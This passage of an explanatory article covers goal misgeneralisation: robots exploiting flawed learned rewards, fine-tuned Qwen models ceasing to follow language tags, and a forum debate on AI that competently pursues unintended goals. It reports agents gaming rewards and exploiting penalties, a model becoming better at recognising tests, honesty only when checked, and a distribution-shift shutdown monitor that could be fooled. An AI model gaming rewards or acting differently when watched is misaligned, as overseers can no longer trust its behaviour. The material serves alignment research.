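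Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with simulated robots. They generated the preferences from a known true reward instead of collecting them from people, so they could check what the model had learned. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Agent's success with learned reward | Agent's success with true reward |
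|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models scored these failing agents higher than the agents trained on the true reward. The failing agents had found behaviour that earned high learned reward, so poor optimisation can't explain their failures.

In most training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative if the spoon is behind it. The rewards −|d| and −d are identical for every approach from the front. But 10 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −10 and −d is +10. The reward model had learned something like −d, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

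The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the model gave it a small positive weight. The robot spun so fast that even this small weight produced a high score. People choose the photographs a classifier receives, but an agent seeks out situations with a high learned reward, and these may be the ones where the reward model is wrong.

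Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly helped the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needed. Penalising the agent for leaving the training distribution made performance even worse, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty.

In a separate feeding test, the reward model could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled its contents, and succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model could observe the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time even though it could not observe the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the goal but not to carry out the task.

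### Language models that stop following an instruction

Language models already have many learned habits when developers train them further. One group of researchers tested whether further training can change a habit that the training data never contradicts. They trained released models, mostly from the Qwen family, on prompts where two behaviours agree, then tested them on prompts where the two differ.

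In one test, every training prompt carried a tag specifying an answer in English, so following the tag and always answering in English fit the examples equally well. Before this training, the model answered in Spanish when the tag specified Spanish. Afterwards, it tended to answer in English whatever language the tag specified, although it kept most of its general abilities. Unlike a feature absent from training, the English tag appeared in every example, so training could change the model's response to it.

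The result depended on how the tag varied in training. When the training tags specified English, French or German at random, the model still answered in Spanish when given a new tag for Spanish. When they specified only different varieties of English, it answered in English despite the Spanish tag. Ignoring the tag would have caused many training errors in the first case but few in the second.

Small details also affected the results. When the researchers swapped the two languages, training on Spanish requests did not stop the model from following English ones. Training a model to mention plants made it ignore later requests to mention animals, but training it to mention elephants did not make it ignore requests to mention cats. The researchers suggest that regularisation may erode a response that training doesn't need, but that would not explain why other unused abilities survived. The researchers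 found no general rule for predicting the outcome.

An obvious response is to vary more features in training. A 2026 proposal would add examples, in many different contexts, of the decisions that matter most for safety, such as whether to evade human control. It compares this with teaching a network to recognise forks. If all the forks in the training data have three to five tines, a designer can see that forks with two or six are missing.

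Commenters objected that nobody knows how to list the corresponding dimensions for text. Tines can be counted, but there is no agreed way to measure how different two conversations are, and covering even slightly more of such a large space could take vastly more data. The author agreed that this is unsolved. For example, training for honesty might teach a model to be honest only when someone can check, if the training examples never distinguish that from being honest in general.

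Another commenter thought developers had already tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it had made the model better at recognising tests. If high-stakes examples in training all look artificial, then high stakes and artificiality are tied features, and good behaviour on those examples would not show how the model acts when the stakes are real.

### Why a wrong goal can come with trained skills

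The online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* concerns an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, about which failures are possible. Christiano distinguishes systems that perform poorly in a new situation from systems that competently pursue an unintended goal. Gradient descent makes a part of a model competent only by adjusting it according to its effect on training results. A part that does nothing during training therefore cannot be competent, so a system that competently pursues an unintended goal must use parts that were active in training.

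Hidden units that no training example activates have leftover random weights, which may disturb an answer but are very unlikely to contain a skilled plan. This is a reason not to expect a complex new ability to appear in an unused part of a network. Researchers may also be able to find dangerous mechanisms by studying a model's activity on its training data.

The person who started the discussion made a stronger claim, that an agent too far from its training data to keep its intended goal will not act intelligently either. One reply rejected this because the same mechanisms can keep working in a new situation without serving the same goal. For example, the CoinRun agent had practiced running and jumping in thousands of levels, and it used those skills to go past the coin because its training had not determined where it should go.

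Langosco and colleagues drew the same distinction in a small grid world. They calculated the probability that a path came from pursuing some goal rather than from a fixed response to nearby squares. It was 99.99% for paths to the goal's old location, as high as for paths to the correct goal, and 6.7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

Christiano's argument probably rules out less for large language models, because pretraining exercises so many abilities. A model that has learned to write persuasive letters and working programs can use both for a goal that its later training never tested.

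Another participant suggested shutting a system down whenever its inputs no longer resemble the training data. A second network would try to compress each input using patterns from training, and a large error would trigger the shutdown. For instance, a factory robot that opened an outside door would stop when it saw daylight and buildings. Someone replied that a new machine with its own AI might look enough like the old equipment to pass this test, even though the robot had never learned how to behave around it.
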